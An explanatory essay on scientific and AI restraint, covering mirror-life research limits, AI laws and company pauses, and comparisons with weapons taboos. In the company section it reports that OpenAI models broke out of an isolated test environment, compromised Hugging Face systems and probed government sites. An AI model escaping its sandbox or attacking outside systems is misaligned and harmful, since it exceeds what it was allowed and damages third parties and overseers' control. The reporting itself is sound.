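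China has since tightened its law, making it a crime in 2021 to implant an edited embryo. A 2020 survey by the ethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few of them with exceptions, and that no country expressly allowed it. The American barrier is weaker because it rests on a clause in the federal budget, which Congress first adopted in 2015 and has to keep renewing. The clause stops the drug regulator from considering applications for clinical trials that use edited embryos. In Stanford FSI's *Health Policy Forum*, the law professor Hank Greely says that expert bodies' guidance on genome editing has largely been followed.

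This restraint is now under commercial pressure. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported in June 2026 that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, which alarmed some colleagues. Origin Genomics, a New York startup, wants to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026). The company is trying to prove safety first, which is one of the two things the 2015 summit asked for. The other was broad agreement in society, which laboratory results cannot supply. Private investors can also pay for work that public funders refuse to support.

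### Mirror life

The newest limit concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist but might be possible to build in 10 to 30 years. Many biological molecules can take two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse.

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognize invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, and experiments show that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror ones. Mirror bacteria could still grow on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror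 images, so they might spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Scientists could make them depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but someone else could later remove that safeguard.

Several of the 38 authors had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. Kate Adamala, the first author, had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave 4 million dollars to a team that aimed to "design, construct and safely deploy" mirror cells, according to Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, and public funders in China and Europe supported related projects.

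The paper recommended that funders refuse to support the creation of mirror organisms, and it suggested stopping anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. It proposed no new limits on most research into single mirror molecules, which could become useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

The response was fast. In 2025, two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Several American funders have since said they will not fund such work. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but by February 2026 the major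 scientific bodies had not declared one. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

On 20 July 2026, the US government went further and barred federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful (United States Government, 2026). A footnote in the policy includes the creation of mirror organisms. Institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. The policy does not ban privately funded work, but universities that receive federal money for life sciences must report any such work they do with other funds, according to the research-ethics training provider CITI Program. In September, the Chinese site Huxiu reported that no government had yet passed a law against mirror life research. It also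 quoted the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime advocate of stricter oversight, who thought the American policy could turn out too loose or too strict in practice.

Some scientists think the alarm is exaggerated or premature. The chemist David Perrin told the immunologists' association AAI (2025) that the article in *Science* inflated the danger and said too little about how the immune system might respond and which drugs might work. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, but the evidence on immunity is less certain. Researchers can study both questions with mirror molecules, without building a mirror cell. If the results are reassuring, the norm could be relaxed, as the recombinant DNA rules were, because the *Science* article called for restraint "unless compelling evidence emerges" that mirror life would be safe.

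So far, few biologists have had to give up much. The Carnegie Endowment contrasts mirror bacteria, which seem to offer few benefits, with nuclear weapons, which gave countries a strategic advantage. The objection that Downs and his colleagues raised therefore applies here too. A harder test will be the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. It would make mirror drugs easier to manufacture but also bring scientists closer to building a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert whom Ireland interviewed, would rather nobody built one, but he knows that others disagree.

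### Why colleagues complied

In all three cases, the first people to object could have done the forbidden work or had invented the tools for it, so other biologists could not easily dismiss them as ignorant or hostile to science. Shared training mattered too, because a microbiologist can follow an argument about bacterial escape and check its weak points, whereas a minister has to take it on trust. Two Nobel laureates and sixteen members of national academies helped write the mirror life warning. Scientists of that standing review grant applications and recommend younger scientists for jobs.

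Funders backed that disapproval with penalties. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with genetically altered cells without his university's approval. The NIH withdrew some of his grants, and he had to give up a senior post. Journals can withhold credit by refusing to publish. *Nature* and *Science* rejected the first report of gene editing in human embryos, in 2015, partly on ethical grounds, according to its lead author. But another journal published it within weeks, so a few editors cannot suppress a line of research unless the others also refuse to publish it.

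All these pressures work on people who want to stay in the profession, but have little effect on a well-funded company, a secret state laboratory or someone who expects to be famous. By Hurd's distinction, a biologist who holds back to keep a grant acts from self-interest. Adamala's decision is better evidence of internalization, because she stopped before any funder required her to.

In 2011, two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Thirty-nine flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this research in January 2012 and extended it to a year. They then resumed the work because they thought its public health benefits outweighed the risks. Critics, including Lipsitch, disagreed. Unlike the scientists who might create mirror life, these respected researchers had active projects that they wanted to continue. Further limits came from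 governments.

### Restraint against large rewards

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarizes researcher Jeffrey Heninger's case studies of three technologies that people held back from despite large potential benefits.

| Technology | What going ahead might have gained | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year, for 1 to 10 billion | Opposition from climate scientists and activists, even to small experiments |
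| Nuclear power | In some countries, tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year | Bans and costly safety rules |
| Infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines | Vaccines perhaps more than a month sooner | Medical ethics and review boards |

AI Impacts attributes much of this to social norms, especially when regulation backs them. A drug company that infected volunteers without approval would have risked both a fine and its standing in medicine. Regulators also have reason to be cautious because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Restraint can also sustain itself. Opponents of geoengineering say that nobody has shown it to be safe, but blocking experiments prevents anyone from showing this.

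We cannot tell from these cases how often restraint succeeds, because Heninger chose them because they showed restraint. To estimate a rate, a researcher would need a list of tempting technologies chosen without regard to the outcome. Even that list would miss ideas that scientists dropped before anyone wrote them down and programmes that governments kept secret.

AI Impacts also admits that it does not know how tempted anyone was. Cooling the planet might benefit the world by trillions of dollars, but no company could collect most of that benefit as profit, and a vaccine maker might have earned little more by finishing a month earlier. Any single actor might have stood to gain closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, and it expects the profits from AI to be easier to capture.

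A norm that depends on a few prestigious scientists can also collapse quickly. According to AI Impacts, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Outdoor experiments remained rare, but in 2025 Stardust, a startup developing particles to reflect sunlight, raised 60 million dollars from investors in the hope that governments would one day pay to use the particles. AI Impacts doubts that scientists could make a topic taboo in AI, where many people have already built careers.

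## What restraint on AI exists so far among states, companies and researchers

People in AI have called for restraint more often than they have practised it. The most prominent call came in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, as did Elon Musk, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The AI companies still went on training models, although two of them have delayed some of that work. By contrast, the biologists who called for a moratorium in 1974 stopped the experiments themselves.

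AI restraint means not building or not using AI systems judged too dangerous, or waiting until stated conditions are met. Some of it is now law and more is promised, but little of it has required anyone to give up much.

### States

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no treaty and set up no way to verify compliance. Neither government gave up much, because neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. A government might want one if it feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system for that situation in the 1980s but still left the final order to officers in a bunker. States therefore come close to taking human control of a launch for granted. But the Lima statement leaves both governments free to use AI in the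 warning systems that tell a president whether an attack is under way.

States have accepted much less restraint where AI would be useful in battle. On 21 November 2026, after thirteen years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to draw up rules on autonomous weapons within two years, without deciding whether the rules would be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks were held under a convention whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any member could have blocked the text. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree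 to more talks*, 2026).

The hundred countries that support a ban are well over the third of all states at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to reach its tipping point. As with landmines, however, the countries that make the weapons are not among them. Supporters have stayed in a forum where those countries have a veto, whereas Lloyd Axworthy left such a forum in 1996 to pursue a landmine ban. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike on their own have so far been used only occasionally. If Legro is right about military culture, governments would find a ban easier to keep now than after their armies have planned around such drones.

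Laws on frontier AI (the most capable general models at a given time) apply to companies rather than armies. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) compares three American state laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) explains the Illinois audits.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
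| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | In stages from February 2025 | Bans on some uses, risk assessment for the most capable models, detailed duties for "high-risk" uses |

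None of the three state laws forbids companies from building a dangerous model. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and New York dropped a clause that would have barred the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California does require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and to explain any major change publicly within 30 days. This turns a promise into a legal duty, as Koh describes, but each company still writes its own framework.

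The EU has postponed its most burdensome AI rules, the duties for high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment that July delayed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, with effect from December 2026. European governments thus moved faster on a ban that hardly any company would oppose in public than on duties that would affect thousands of firms.

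The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it provides for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards, but mentions future laws only vaguely. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start".

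Washington is debating whether federal law should override the state laws, so there may soon be a test of what happens when enforcement ends. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. If Congress removed the state requirements without replacing them, outsiders could see which companies kept publishing frameworks and reporting incidents.

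Voters would probably support stricter rules. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, cited by Our World in Data (November 2026), 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Opinion varies by region, with Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* finding more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. None of these questions covered what people would give up for slower progress, so the polls are better evidence of worry than of a norm.

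### Companies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

Some AI companies have since weakened their safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train more capable models until it had adequate safeguards, but TIME reported in February 2026 that it had dropped this promise. Anthropic argued that stopping would help nobody if others carried on. Promises that depend on what rivals do resemble the reservations that most governments attached to the Geneva Protocol.

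In 2018, protests by thousands of employees against Google's work on a Pentagon drone project led the company to promise not to build AI for weapons. Google deleted the pledge in February 2025, and two senior executives explained that democracies should lead in a global competition for AI. By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's distinction, Google was rejecting the norm itself, not arguing about how it applied.

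Anthropic held to a similar limit under more pressure, refusing to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Few AI companies have kept a promise at the risk of losing such a large customer. But Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because it considered current models too unreliable, a reason that would weaken as the models improve.

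American companies have already faced one partial withdrawal of enforcement. In 2023 Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to share the results of their safety tests with the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the leading companies kept testing their models and publishing most of the results, though not all did so reliably. Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual safety report and published one only the following month. Several companies had published such reports before the order, so the fact that they continued shows that the practice had become routine, but not that the order changed their views.

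In China, the developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Moonshot gave up some capability, but little compared with the gain over its previous model, which had scored 33 percent. It then let anyone download the new model, so a sufficiently skilled user could train some of the missing ability back in.

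OpenAI has paused training twice, both times after something went wrong. During an internal test in the summer of 2026, its models broke out of their isolated environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). On 18 August, OpenAI linked slower development to that incident and to early signs that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own framework (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

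KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* covers the second pause, in September. A week later OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). By mid-November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked second in the world. OpenAI evidently gave up some time but stayed near the front of the field. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Its researchers' objections seem to have had more influence after the company was publicly embarrassed.

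### Anthropic's delay and its critics

Anthropic's delay is a better test of whether a company can resist temptation because, by its own account, no incident prompted it. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The company wanted time to protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, or how well it follows human intentions and values. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, to prevent AI systems from building ever better successors without human involvement.

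Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much a pretraining pause of that length would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is much shorter than the pause because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

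| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume the wait applies at every step. They suggest the 14-day rule, which attracted mostly scorn, could matter more than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps to the rule. Lifland also values the rule as practice in a technique that governments might later require. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) corrects the slower speed to 85.

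How much Anthropic gave up by the delay is hard to measure. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the news, eleven days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Investors may have expected caution to attract customers, or thought the delay trivial. Anthropic probably gave up more by reassigning staff. It had already moved dozens of engineers and researchers to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

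One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether this was "safety-washing", since a company could call an ordinary gap between two training runs a pause. Another replied that an employee would expose such a blatant trick. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, and they could check such claims better than readers of an essay can.

Other critics distrust the motives behind the calls for a slowdown. According to Axios (December 2026), Sacks called Amodei's proposed legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. Costly testing rules could protect the largest companies from newcomers. But New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a waiting period would most hold back the company with the best model. The charge is a good reason to examine how a rule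 treats small developers, but it does not show that the rule is unnecessary.

Companies that slow down together may also be breaking competition law. In September 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A week later chatbot subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed by the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The biologists of 1974 could openly agree to stop because they were not selling competing products.

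### Researchers

In March 2023 an open letter asked all laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company stopped. In October 2025 another statement called for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly everything) until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, signed it, but few employees of the leading companies did.

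More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026. It stated that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to create that option. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this should ideally be uncontroversial, because governments and companies that have not prepared in advance will be unable to coordinate when they need to. He may be right, but unlike the biologists' letter of 1974, this one did not commit anyone to postpone any work.

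Some senior scientists have personally gone further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September that laboratories may need to slow down as they automate research and find their models harder to monitor (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). Others have resigned. Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over safety concerns and spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Resignation is the clearest personal sacrifice in this record, but it also leaves the company with one fewer person arguing for restraint.

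People who stay may be at risk too. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being faulted for the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press (October 2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages.

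Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the three feared that how OpenAI communicated them would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly. California's law protects staff who report catastrophic risks to public authorities or to responsible people inside the company. METR is a private organization, so the law may not cover what they told it. AI researchers are still much freer than the Soviet biologists were, because they can go to the press, a court or a rival employer.

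### Limits that people no longer argue about

Refusing to help anyone make biological or chemical weapons is the best candidate for an AI limit that people take for granted, apart from human control of nuclear launches. Leading developers train their models to refuse such requests, and none publicly defends answering them. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model before it had established that the model needed them, and OpenAI did the same with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Acting without proof of danger suggests that the companies have partly internalized the limit, though both also had lawsuits and bad publicity to fear. The limit was easy to adopt because international treaties had already banned the weapons and a company earns almost nothing by helping to make them.

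No older taboo supports a limit on how fast companies improve their models, and even people who want to slow down disagree about how much. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lotz reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Sacks rejects even Amodei's milder plan. Companies and governments have little to internalize yet, because the participants are still arguing about what the norm should be.

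## What makes AI restraint harder to internalize than weapons taboos

Gas and the atomic bomb had each killed large numbers of people before states signed the Geneva Protocol against gas in 1925 and began negotiating over the bomb in 1946. The November 2026 version of *The Tragedy of Productivity*, by the technology consultant Dasdan, compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions and rates AI as harder to restrain on most of them. The table summarizes these ratings, which are Dasdan's own judgements, not measurements.

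| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to its owner | Limited, mainly military | High, mainly military | Extreme, both military and economic |
| Separating peaceful from military use | Partly possible | Partly possible | Not possible |
| Verification | Inspections for chemical weapons, none for biological | Inspectors can track materials | Software is hard to observe, large computing sites less so |
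| Reputation | Taboo | Stigma and prestige | Prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying |
| Time available | Decades before a full treaty | Decades before a full treaty | Possibly much less |

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and these works describe two more differences. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, and there is no agreement about AI's danger like the one about nuclear weapons that followed Hiroshima. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

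### No Hiroshima, and no agreement about the danger

The nuclear taboo grew out of pictures and testimony from two destroyed cities, while the case for AI restraint still rests mostly on argument. Writing in Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who has long funded work on nuclear security, compared AI with nuclear science in the 1930s, when anyone who predicted a mushroom cloud would have sounded like a crank.

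States and scientists have sometimes acted before a disaster, though. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them in war, and biologists gave up on creating mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Neither group had to sacrifice much. A disaster does not guarantee agreement either. In 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the materials and plants needed for atomic bombs. The Soviet Union rejected it. One work that Hatz reviews concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. China could say the same of an AI treaty that froze the American lead.

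Disagreement about whether the danger exists may be a bigger obstacle. Many people doubt that advanced AI could escape human control, whereas nobody doubted in 1915 that chlorine killed, even though Germany claimed it was no crueller than artillery.

Suppose two countries each choose between restraint and racing. They face a prisoner's dilemma if each ranks racing alone first, mutual restraint second, a mutual race third, and holding back alone last. Each then does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. They face a trust dilemma if mutual restraint is at least as good for each country as racing alone, because a country that expects the other to hold back then has no reason to race. Dasdan finds it plausible that frontier AI is a prisoner's dilemma but does not claim to have proved it, and cites other researchers who prefer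 to describe it as a trust dilemma.

Which game the countries are in depends largely on what their leaders believe. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online companion to a book which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, imagines a leader who sees a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of extinction. If this leader weighs outcomes by their probability, building is worthwhile whenever the prize is worth more than a nineteenth of what extinction would destroy. If the two percentages were swapped, the prize would have to be worth more than nineteen times what extinction would destroy, so the leader would not want to build superintelligence even if no other country were trying to.

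A shared norm can be enough in a trust dilemma, because it gives each side a reason to expect restraint from the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, the norm has to change what governments want, which is the harder process Hurd describes.

However, supporters of a rule do not all need the same reason for it. Pacifism, fear of being drawn into an ally's wars and distrust of conservatives have all led Japanese people to support keeping Article 9. People who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI might agree on limits that also make terrorism or sudden mass unemployment less likely.

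### Benefits, and a line that moves

A ban on nerve gas deprives almost nobody of anything useful, but AI is already part of ordinary work. Dasdan considers the overlap between AI's economic and military uses the most important barrier to restraint. Even if armies agreed to slow down, companies would keep developing AI for profit, and their work would help the armies.

The Chemical Weapons Convention handles a similar overlap between civilian and military uses by banning purposes. A factory may make a toxic chemical for dye but not for a weapon. That method fails for AI because a company could cause a disaster with a product it meant to be helpful. As Robichaud points out in Asterisk, safety experts worry just as much about a civilian system that does not do what its makers intended.

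The best reply is to limit something that inspectors can count. Several proposals would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. People could still use existing systems, so they would keep most of the benefits they already have. But researchers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computing, so governments would have to lower the cap repeatedly to hold the danger steady. People would find it harder to feel strongly about a cap that a committee revises every year than about the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, which they take for granted partly because it has not moved since 1945.

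### Prestige and the case for a quick stigma

Building the best model brings a company money, recruits and admiration. Nuclear weapons once offered countries similar prestige, and experts expected them to spread. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country able to build a bomb had yet resisted the temptation, and in 1963 President Kennedy warned of 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s, but today there are nine. In Asterisk, Robichaud partly credits alliances, export controls and the threat of force for the low number, but suggests that the norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more. A technology's reputation can therefore reverse, although here the rules took about three decades to become strong.

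A moral backlash might work faster than a treaty. AI could take people's jobs, flood the internet with sexual deepfakes or help someone commit a massacre, and each would add to fears that films and novels have already spread. If the public came to see AI research as evil rather than merely risky, graduates would choose other careers and investors would sell. Banks, landlords and suppliers might refuse to deal with the laboratories. Neighbours and colleagues would report secret projects, which would make verification easier. AI researchers are used to high status, so they may also be worse at withstanding contempt than people in fields that have always been controversial.

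American opinion has moved in this direction. In Pew Research Center surveys, people more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one by 2026 (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (Political Wire, 2026) reports an October poll in which 57 percent called AI bad for society and about two-thirds opposed building new data centres. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) cites a New York Times analysis in which a pollster calls the campaign against data centres a "bottom up, organic movement". Pew also found that young people were the most pessimistic. If they keep these views as they age, generational turnover will strengthen the stigma.

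But people are also using AI more. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, and half of American adults now use a chatbot, more than twice the share in 2023, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Relying on AI makes it harder to condemn wholeheartedly. Opponents of a data centre may also care more about the site than about the models, in which case the company can build elsewhere. Their protests could still slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, even if no one has internalized a limit on dangerous models.

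Schneider, in *A case for AI taboos*, argues that when people cannot judge a temptation well, cultures protect them by forbidding much more than the harmful act. Some religions, for example, ban all statues, not only the worship of them. Schneider's proposed taboos include passing on a chatbot's raw output and giving a bot a human name. The argument could also apply to AI laboratories, since a team that is sure it would stop in time may be a poor judge of itself. But the taboos Schneider proposes concern manners, and a developer could observe all of them while training a dangerous model.

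A stigma strong enough to empty the laboratories would also probably drive out the most conscientious researchers first.

### Technologies that nobody built

States have given up dangerous technologies more often than the history of arms races suggests. The physicist Edward Teller wanted a bomb with a yield of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but it never got past the design stage. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty failed. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, depending on how one counts, and abandoned most of them. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher whom Dasdan cites as a dissenting voice, uses nuclear history to argue that states can manage or stop arms races.

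Unbuilt weapons leave few traces, so people probably underestimate how often governments hold back. When they do notice a case, they tend to assume the technology would not have worked. That was sometimes the reason, but some governments gave up workable projects because of treaties, public pressure or concern about the risks.

AI lacks several features that made restraint on weapons easier. Many of the abandoned weapons projects needed years of spending before they produced anything useful, and a single ministry or agency could cancel them. An AI company can sell every model it makes on the way to a more dangerous one, and if it stops, its rivals carry on.

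### Verification and private companies

Inspectors can measure enriched uranium, but they cannot tell from outside a data centre what its computers are training. Anyone who steals a finished model can copy it as often as they like. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms if governments develop methods in time and concentrate on chips, which are physical objects with few manufacturers. Other works in the review accept this approach but note that chips give off no radiation and that tracking them does little good once someone has released a dangerous model.

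When compliance is hard to verify, countries have more need to internalize a rule, as the Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention showed. Internalizing it is also harder, because countries that cannot see one another complying have less reason to trust that a norm exists.

The number of private companies involved is less new, since the Chemical Weapons Convention already covers thousands of firms through national law. But toxic agents were never the chemical industry's main business, whereas the leading AI companies exist to build the most capable models. However, very few companies can afford to train such models, and small groups coordinate more easily than large ones.

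### Speed

The evaluator METR tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year.

At that pace, it would have almost quadrupled during the seven months of the biologists' moratorium in 1974–75. It would grow about ten-thousandfold in the four years that an agency with fast turnover might need to persuade half its staff to accept a new rule. Article 9 took about fourteen years to become secure in Japan, which is too long for the calculation to mean anything.

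The doubling time seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the estimate changed by less than 10 percent each time. The task lengths are less certain. One kind of error could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though at this rate that is only about four months of progress.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that AI does much worse on real work than on tests. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, and a stricter standard of 80 percent success, Naam finds that estimates based on METR's measure overstate the length of tasks models can handle there by factors of 33 and 41. If that gap stayed constant, it would delay the projected abilities by only about a year and a half. Naam also reports that the gap is growing. This is the more important objection,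 because it would mean that real abilities are improving more slowly than test results. METR found weaknesses too. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

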